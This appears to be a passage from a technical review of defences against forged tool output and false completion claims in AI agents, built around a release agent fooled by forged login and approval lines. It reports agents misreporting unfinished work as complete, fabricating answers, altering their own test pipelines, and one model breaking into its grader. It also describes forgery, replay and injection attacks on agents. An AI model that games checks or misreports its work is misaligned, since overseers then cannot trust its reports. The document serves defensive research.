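Suppose the software company adds a gate to the release agent's harness, using ordinary code that blocks publication unless a receipt supports the administrator's login and the approval. The table shows what the gate would have to check to stop four kinds of false login.

| Cause of the false login | Receipt available | Check that would expose it |
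|---|---|---|
| The build agent invents a login call | None | Every claimed login has a receipt |
| Someone reuses an old receipt | Valid, from an earlier login | The receipt belongs to this release and nobody has used it before |
| A real command prints an attacker's text | Valid, for reading a file | The call contacted the login service |
| An attacker controls the harness | Valid, for a login that never happened | None that uses only the harness's receipts |

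A receipt is most useful against an invented call, because the gate finds no receipt and refuses. A gate that required a receipt showing that the agent had fetched the code could also have stopped the forged code review that Choi and colleagues demonstrated. The signature adds little in that case, because the harness that made the calls would also run the merge and could check its own unsigned list. A signature becomes important when the record leaves the harness, for example in a log that another agent reads.

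A replay attack reuses a genuine receipt, such as one from yesterday's login. The receipt already has a valid code, so copying it requires no key. Basu's verifier keeps a list of the current session's receipts, so it should reject one from another session, but it might accept an earlier receipt from the same session. In ZeroClaw, all conversations share one key, so a receipt from one conversation also verifies in another. ZeroClaw Labs says its design targets a model's fabrications, not forgery between conversations.

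One remedy is a nonce, a random number that a system accepts only once. *Cryptographic Attestation of Tool Responses for Gating Autonomous Agent Actions* (2026), a short technical disclosure, describes a tool receipt that includes a nonce and the time, and a gate that rejects any receipt that is old, already used or for a different resource. The gate can also require receipts from several independent tools before it allows an important action.

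A receipt can also be recent and genuine but support the wrong claim. To guard against this, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, use a single hash that covers the exact claim, its position in the agent's output, the source passage, the source's version and the sequence of calls. Moving any of these parts to another record should cause a mismatch. They tested the check by moving valid parts between records, such as attaching one answer's evidence to another answer, and it detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions. When they moved only the claims, it detected 99%, compared with 18% for a system that kept citations and execution logs separately.

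Authenticating the record doesn't show that the source supports the claim. Hu and colleagues' software rejected all 144 records with structural damage, but it accepted all 16 claims written to defeat its simple test of shared words. Hu and colleagues leave the question of support to another evaluator, and they assume that the software recording the run is trustworthy.

The third row of the table is the original build example. The build agent runs a command to display a file from the proposed change, and the file contains the two false lines. The receipt correctly authenticates both the command and its output. A gate that only checks authenticated output for the words "login accepted" would let the release through, so the gate must also check which tool produced those words. If agents log in and read files through the same command shell, both receipts list the shell as the tool, so the gate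 must examine the command too.

The harness's receipts offer no protection if an attacker controls the harness, because the attacker can use its key to sign any record. Maxwell's separate program makes forgery harder, since an attacker who takes over only the agent's process does not get the key. But the program records only the calls that pass through it, so an agent with direct access to a shell could act without producing a receipt.

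### Keys shared between organisations

An HMAC uses the same key to create and check a code, so anyone who can verify a receipt can also forge one. This is acceptable inside one harness, but not between organisations that don't fully trust each other. Suppose an outside laboratory runs the build agent and shares its key with the software company. If a faulty release reaches customers, the company could produce a receipt for tests that the laboratory never ran, or the laboratory could disown a receipt it had issued. An auditor could not tell which of them had created a given receipt.

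Public-key signatures avoid this problem. The laboratory signs receipts with a private key that it keeps secret and publishes a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The company, its customers and an auditor can then verify a receipt, and only the laboratory could have signed it unless somebody stole its private key.

Anthropic signs the reasoning its models produce so that its own service can recognise it when an application sends it back. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that such signatures authenticate a record for the provider but don't let outsiders verify where it came from.

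Organisations also need a common format. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes one that uses Ed25519, an established public-key method. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and is not itself a standard. It may be cited only as "work in progress", and it expires on 2 March 2027 unless Farley replaces it. Of the 11 implementations it lists, eight come from Farley's organisations, and none of the other three issues receipts.

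Farley's main receipt type records whether an agent may use a tool. An "allow" receipt shows that a policy permitted the call, not that the call ran or succeeded. A release agent that took permission to log in as proof of a login would make the same mistake as with the forged line. Farley says that proof of execution needs a separate receipt issued after the call. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), another individual draft, covers such receipts, which record whether the call succeeded and can also carry the caller's signature.

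Farley acknowledges other ways to misuse a valid signature. The draft doesn't require a nonce, so implementers must add one if they need strong protection against replay. Verifiers must also obtain the public key from somewhere other than the receipt, because an attacker could sign a false receipt with a new key and enclose the matching public key.

A chain of signed receipts can also be incomplete. If each receipt contains a hash of the one before it, removing a receipt from the middle breaks the chain, but removing the latest ones leaves a shorter chain that still verifies. For example, if an administrator approved version 4.2 at 18:00 and withdrew the approval at 18:10, somebody could delete the second receipt and present the first. To detect this, a verifier needs a signed count of the receipts, stored where the issuer cannot rewrite it.

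A public-key signature doesn't protect against a compromised harness either if the harness holds the private key. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, makes this criticism of Basu's design and proposes that the service receiving the call should sign instead. In the build example, the login service would sign a receipt for each login and publish it, encrypted, in a public log. An attacker who controlled the agent and its harness still could not produce the login service's signature. Each receipt takes only about 0.45 milliseconds of computing, not counting the time to send it to the log.

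This arrangement could also expose the test server that accepts everyone. If the test server has its own key and the gate accepts only the live service's key, the gate will reject the test login.

The receiving service can still lie, or help the agent's operator deceive the owner. The log's operator might return only some of the receipts. If an agent acts without calling a participating service, no receipt is created. The greatest practical obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera put adoption at zero in 2026.

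### Defences that leave the text unsigned

Signed receipts protect decisions that ordinary code checks, but the model still reads ordinary text and may give a user a wrong answer without triggering any of those checks. Choi and colleagues tested defences for this situation using their 108 data attacks on an agent running GPT-5.2. None of the defences used signed receipts.

| Defence | How it works | Successful data attacks |
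|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier screens incoming text | 50.0% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent makes a plan before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | The harness adds an unpredictable suffix to each name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without data-flow rules | A model that cannot call tools reads the outside data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal tracking | Software also labels where data came from | 23.1% |
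| Progent | A policy limits the agent's tool calls | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict tracking | Labels also cover decisions that depend on the data | 0% |

Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, identified none of the 108 attacks that forged data, but it identified 326 of 935 attacks (35%) that injected instructions. The classifier looks for suspicious commands, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and forged data contain none. Choi and colleagues suggest also training classifiers on forged records, which might catch crude imitations but not perfect ones.

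The attack leaves IsolateGPT's plan intact but corrupts the data the agent uses to carry it out. A release agent could follow its plan to read the log, confirm the approval and publish, even though the approval was forged. Progent did better because its rules can restrict the details of a call, for instance by allowing payments only to certain accounts. It still let through 24 of the 108 attacks, because somebody has to write a rule that covers the detail the attacker changes.

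#### Randomised names

A harness that randomises field names might change "author" to "author_k4t9zq" and tell the model to trust only fields with that suffix. An attacker who wrote a comment the day before cannot know the suffix. The agent completed 83.3% of its harmless tasks with this defence, slightly less than the 86.5% it completed without it.

The 31 attacks that still worked all added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a transaction in an account history. The agent included the item in its total even though the item's field names had the wrong suffix. An attacker who knew about the defence could choose to use only attacks of this kind, so the 28.7% may understate the risk.

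The tests with single tool results leave it unclear why the defence works. On web pages, where agents refer to each button by a random identifier, attacks without the right identifier always failed. When Choi and colleagues gave the attacker the right one, success rose to 60–100%, depending on the model, as expected if secrecy provides the protection. On JSON data, however, attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time even with the correct suffix. The extra instruction about which fields to trust may have made the models more careful, or the unusual names may have made the structure clearer. Choi and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

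Random names and receipts both rely on a value the attacker can't predict. Code checks a receipt exactly, but with random names the model has to notice a wrong suffix and act on it. Random names also need a format with named fields, so they would not protect a plain-text build log. If the build agent mistook the two false lines for real records and wrote them into a structured log, its own harness might give them the correct suffix.

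#### Removing suspicious characters

Sanitisation removes quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from text that outsiders wrote. This nearly stopped the attacks on JSON but made the models worse at answering harmless questions. On web pages, attack success fell to between 0% and 26.7%, but accuracy on harmless questions also fell, from 98–100% to 67–81%.

Sanitising a comment by removing punctuation can make a file path useless to a developer who needs it to open the file. Sanitisation also does not stop a forged approval written in plain words.

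#### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL splits the agent's work between two models. The main model chooses the tool calls and never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and returns specific values, such as an author's name, but cannot call tools. This keeps planted instructions from reaching the main model, but the quarantined model can still mistake a forged name for the real one, so a quarter of the data attacks still worked.

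Data-flow tracking labels each value with its source, and rules determine what the agent may do with it. A rule might forbid a payment to an account number that came from a stranger's email, even if the number looks genuine. In the normal version of CaMeL, 23.1% of attacks still succeeded. Choi and colleagues reported a bug that made the software lose labels when the quarantined model extracted values, so the result is weak evidence of how well normal tracking could work.

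The strict version also tracks indirect influence. Suppose the release agent's program publishes version 4.2 if the log contains an approval. No text from the log goes into the publishing command, so a system that tracks only copied values would miss the log's influence. Strict tracking labels the decision to publish as dependent on the log, and a rule can then block publication.

None of the 108 attacks succeeded against the strict version, but the agent completed only 35 of 96 harmless tasks (36.5%), down from 83 (86.5%). Many ordinary requests, such as adding a meeting from an email to a calendar, require an agent to act on something an outsider wrote. Strict rules block many of these actions along with the attacks. Some attacks may also have failed only because the agent no longer got far enough in the task.

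Strict tracking suits the release agent's task better than most office work, because the approval can come from a source that strangers cannot write to. If the harness fetches the approval directly from the company's approval system and labels it as trusted, the agent can publish while still treating the build log as untrusted. If the approval appears only in the log, the rule would block genuine releases as well as forged ones.

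## Tests of defences that check the state of the system

A receipt can prove that a tool ran and returned a certain text without proving that the intended change happened. For example, a storage service can accurately report that it has accepted a transfer job even if the file never reaches its destination. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response channel, through which an agent learns about an action, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the outside system. The response can wrongly suggest either success or failure. A payment may go through, for instance, although the agent receives only a timeout error.

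### Reading the result back

A read-back check tests whether the affected system meets a specified condition, called a postcondition. To confirm that a customer's account had been activated, Mansoor and colleagues required both an active status and a recorded activation time. Checking only that a record exists would not be enough, because a half-finished write can also leave one. Read-back checks only read, so software can repeat them safely. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, applies such checks to database records, files and sent messages.

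*Veritas* (2026) describes a system for generating these checks and includes a case that closely resembles the false login in the build log. A customer-service agent had to verify a customer's identity, which leaves a record in a database. The researchers removed the call that logged the verification, so only the conversation suggested that it had taken place. A checker generated without Veritas also looked for words such as "date of birth" in the conversation. Veritas's checker accepted only the database record, and it rejected the run, as did the benchmark's official checker.

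In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) tested read-back checks on a live data service that spans several storage sites. Agents had to copy a file to a named site or delete a file from every site within 30 seconds. A separate program with read-only access checked the sites every three seconds, and its results never entered the agent's context. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5, attempted each task eight times.

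With no fault deliberately introduced, 33 of the 56 copies arrived in time. Of the 56 deletions, 40 succeeded in time. The table shows how other ways of judging completion would have handled the same runs.

| Basis for accepting the task as complete | Late or missing copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
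| No failed call or health alarm | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A model's judgement of the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One read of the state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The table omits the repeated checks because their results defined which runs had succeeded, so they could not be wrong by this measure.

The model that judged transcripts never accepted a failure, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. Judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* often made the opposite mistake, taking a confident closing message as evidence of success. A transcript does not contain the state of the system, so a judge that reads only the transcript has to guess from how the work looks whether it succeeded.

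In 20 of the 21 false reports of a finished copy, the agent had read something back first, so skipped checks do not explain most of the false claims. In six cases it found nothing at the destination and reported success anyway. In five it treated the successful submission of the transfer job as proof of arrival, and in four it mistook the size of the whole folder for the size of the file. Telling agents the exact condition and deadline reduced missed copies from 23 to eight, but they still claimed success in six of those eight. Agents can therefore take the readings, but their interpretation should not be final.

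Orzechowski and colleagues then ran trials in which the system released an agent's completion report only after the separate program had detected the required state. Otherwise, the system waited or told the agent to try again. In half of the 112 copying runs, the researchers also delayed the transfer by 35 seconds, so the first attempt was bound to miss the deadline. The system eventually accepted 109 runs and ended the other three as unverified. Later readings did not contradict any of the 109 accepted runs.

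The later readings, like the original ones, checked only the file's size, so a file of the right size with the wrong contents would have passed. The experiment also excluded attackers who try to evade the check. Still, the check raised model charges only modestly, by 5–17% for the two models with itemised bills.

### Choosing what to check

In the storage experiment, a person specified the condition before the agent started. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tried a more general approach, in which a second model works out from the user's instruction what to check. This second model can inspect files and application data but never sees the first agent's plan or its account of the work. It must find the item the user asked for, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a file the first agent made.

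This check caught an agent that had saved only eight of 14 events to a calendar. A file in the downloads folder contained all 14, so a less careful check could have passed the work. But across 108 long desktop tasks, the second model rejected only eight of the 76 imperfect results it examined, and it passed 28 of the 29 correct ones.

Most of the results the check wrongly passed contained a wrong value or rested on a misread instruction. The second model read the same source the same way as the first and reached the same wrong answer. This is another form of the independence problem in the worked example, because separate access to the state does not help if both models make the same mistake. Looking up whether an approval exists should avoid most of these errors, but judging whether the approver understood the change would not.

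A check also needs access to enough of the state. *Coati* (2026), a system for operating phone apps, triggers an audit when an agent says it has finished. In one run the agent had to hide every listing marked as sold. It hid one of six, and the audit accepted its claim because the other five were further down the page. Adding a record of whether the agent had reached the end of the list fixed this.

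Across all tasks, the rate of false completions was 8.0% (9 of 112) without Coati's audit and 5.4% (16 of 299) with it, a difference small enough to be chance. In an earlier trial, two audits timed out and the system reported the tasks as done. A check that times out should leave the result unknown, as Orzechowski and colleagues' program does when it cannot read enough evidence.

### Delays, brief successes and repeated actions

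Many online services are eventually consistent, so a change becomes visible in different places at different times, and a check made too early can miss a real success. A harness therefore needs three results: the condition holds, it does not hold, or it is too early to tell. It also needs a deadline, or it could wait forever. Orzechowski and colleagues keep a missed deadline on record even if the file arrives later, so that readers can see both what happened and whether it happened in time.

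A check made soon after a repair can also pass even if the repair does not last. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a database fault that an outside process restored about once a second, so no repair could hold. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault after a test write succeeded in the short gap before the fault returned. All 11 runs failed checks of the system under continuing traffic. On the normal version of the task, where a repair could hold, the agent fixed the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

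The benchmark's usual grading procedure includes monitoring the system for three minutes after the agent stops, and either restarting the affected service or triggering the fault again. The right waiting time depends on the system, and three minutes would miss a fault that returns every night.

Not knowing whether an action succeeded is most harmful for actions such as payments, which a retry may duplicate. Mansoor and colleagues' software waits after an ambiguous response, checks the system and repeats the action only if the check shows that it did not happen. It also attaches an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise and ignore a repeated request.

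They tested the software in a simulator with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on two tasks with 25 runs in each setting. On the customer task with the most faults, the software cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% and raised task success from 64% to 100%. The agents without it were told to retry without checking, so an ordinary agent without it might have done better. The 100% success rate is also hard to interpret, because the task required exactly one welcome message and 20% of runs still had duplicate actions. Either those duplicates came from other steps or the measure of success missed them.

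In a separate comparison, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for one that also retried when necessary. The difference may not be meaningful, but it suggests that retrying after a failed check is not always worth the risk. For a payment, it may be better to stop and ask a person.

### Running the tests again

A test result leaves no lasting state comparable to a file or a login session, so checking it means running the test again. Truthgate reruns the original tests after a coding agent finishes. The rerun should start from a fresh copy of the finished code, with test files and settings that the agent could not change.

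*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) explains that the settings matter because coding agents sometimes change both a program and the automated process that tests it. A pass from the altered process provides no independent assurance. In the build example, the company should take the test process from the last approved version.

The rerun also has to confirm that the tests ran. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) describes a helper script that could end with "all tests clean" when the program needed to run the tests was missing and none had started. A harness can catch this by comparing the number of completed tests with the expected number.

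Rerunning tests exposes a test that never ran, but it doesn't correct for weak tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages, and 73.8% of the stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages also passed hidden tests of the feature, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages that did. Rerunning the agent's tests would probably have produced the same passes.

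One reason is that agents often test the wrong part of the program. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that in 75.3% of the unsuccessful runs it examined, the agent had skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or had tested a substitute. A helper function could pass its test while the live service still behaved as before. For the release agent, a useful rerun would install the finished version and use it as a customer does.

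Sometimes the failure is already on record, so no rerun is needed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 requests that coding agents had failed. In at least 43 of them, the agent's test output named a test that later failed in grading, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure. *VeeReview* (2026) recommends comparing written claims about automated tests with the recorded results, which takes much less computing than rerunning everything.

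A failed rerun does not prove that the agent lied or that the first result was false. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) notes that network access, computing resources and supporting software versions can all affect tests. The harness should keep both results and the details of both environments so that someone can find out why the results differ.

Research results are harder to reproduce. In *ReproBridge* (2026), new agent sessions repeat the measurements in machine-learning papers, and a separate auditor traces each reported value to the script and execution record that produced it, to find values that a session copied instead of measuring. Such checks need records that many projects do not publish. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% of AI research systems release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds and traces needed for an independent rerun.

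### Checks by the service that receives the request

A harness can omit a check, or an attacker can find a way around it. The service that carries out the action can check more reliably, because every request has to reach it. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) illustrates this with Varda, a fictional travel agent made up of several AI agents. Varda may book a flight only after a successful payment. An attacker gives it a forged record of a payment that never happened, and Varda sends the booking service a payment number from that record.

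The number has the right format, and the booking service accepts it because its designers assumed the agent had already checked the payment. The attacker gets a free flight. Amit would fix this by having the booking service look up the number in the payment database before issuing a ticket. Varda might still accept the forged record, but its request would fail.

The service should confirm that the payment number exists, that the payment succeeded, that it covers this booking and amount, and that nobody has used it before. If the service checked only that the number exists, a customer could reuse the number of an old payment or pay for a cheap flight and book an expensive one.

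Amit works for Akamai, an internet security company, and his article promotes Firewall for AI, a product Akamai sells to detect forged tool output and related attacks. The article gives no test results for the product. The argument for the database lookup doesn't depend on the product.

Agents that fail a task may also be less likely to claim success when another party can check the state of the system. In the simulated customer-service tests in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, false claims of success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. The telecom tasks also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

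### A monitor for final answers

Some tasks produce an answer and change nothing, so there is no new state to read back. For these, Kaynar and colleagues built a Monitor that compares an agent's answer with the tool results it received. The Monitor uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents it supervised. Once an error has appeared, it reviews each step and can send the agent corrective instructions up to five times. It then applies four checks to the final answer.

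| Check | Performed by | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Code | Rejects the answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output |
| Surface | Code | Asks the agent to restate an answer that contains no checkable value |
| Recompute | Code | Recalculates a sum, average or count from the retrieved rows and rejects a mismatch |
| Drift | Model | Rejects an answer to a materially different question |

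The recalculation happens before the grounding check can reject an answer, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output. After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer and resubmit it once, so a mistaken rejection is not necessarily final.

An earlier version relied on a model to judge whether the answer was fabricated. The model could not verify the answers, so its 118 rejections included almost as many correct answers (39) as wrong ones (46). The newer version uses code for most of this work, and the model in the drift check is instructed not to judge fabrication or arithmetic.

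The next table compares the Monitor with no intervention and with the instruction never to invent a value.

| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated with partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Instruction to be honest | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor without the drift check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

The instruction reduced fabrication about as much as the Monitor without its drift check, and with almost no extra computation, but it did not help agents find the right answer. The full Monitor reduced fabrication and also helped agents find the right answer. It needed an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agents took 11 steps. Most of those calls were for supervising the agent's steps, since the checks on the final answer need at most one.

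The benefit varied by agent. With the full Monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The Monitor sometimes rejected a correct result because its recalculation was based on a misreading of the task, so a better recalculation might do less harm. Part of the overall improvement may come from the advice of the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kaynar and colleagues did not test whether giving the tasks directly to that model would have worked as well.

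Partial data remained the main weakness. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the Monitor never acted because no error had appeared. Recalculating revenue from the rows the agent had received would have given the same false total. A forged login can escape detection in a similar way, because the acceptance line appears in a tool result and the Monitor has no independent access to the login service.

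### Checking the two lines in the build log

To check the two lines, the release agent's harness needs its own read-only connections to the login service and the approval system. The build agent must not be able to write to either connection or change the records the harness reads through it. The table lists what to check.

| Condition | Source | Error that a weaker check could miss |
|---|---|---|
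| The administrator's session exists | The live login service | The acceptance came from the test server |
| The approval covers the exact code, identified by its hash | The approval system | Somebody changed the code after approval |
| The approver had authority and did not write the change | The approval system and staff records | The contributor approved their own work |
| Customers receive the approved code | The public download site, after publication | The publishing service accepted the job but did not finish it |

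The first two queries would expose the forged lines, but a real administrator session does not show that the administrator approved this version. Checking the approval therefore matters more than checking the session, and a company that checks the approval properly could publish safely without checking the session.

The harness may be reading an outdated copy of the database. The copy may lack an approval given a minute ago, so the harness should wait and try again before raising an alarm. It may also show an approval that somebody has since withdrawn. This is more serious than a few minutes' delay, because relying on the old approval could put rejected code on customers' computers.

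The condition in the last row of the table can only be checked after publication, when the company may not be able to recall software that customers have installed. The other conditions therefore have to hold before publication. The publishing service is the best place for the final check because it can look up the approval as it releases the code, which leaves little time for somebody to withdraw the approval in between. The company could also send the new version to a small group of customers first, to limit the damage if a check was wrong.

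These checks don't help if an attacker can write to the approval system. The agents that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested nearly always accepted a forged security review in a database, and a read-back check would have found the same forged review there. An agent could also attack the checker. Fu and colleagues report that in earlier versions of their tasks, Claude Opus 5 broke into the system that graded its work. They blame their own design, which had left out the criteria for submitting a repair.

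The company should keep the checker out of both agents' reach and strictly limit who can create an approval. For its most important releases, it can also have the harness contact the named administrator through a channel independent of the approval system. A telephone call would be slow, but an attacker who had altered every record of the approval would still have to deceive the person who supposedly gave it.
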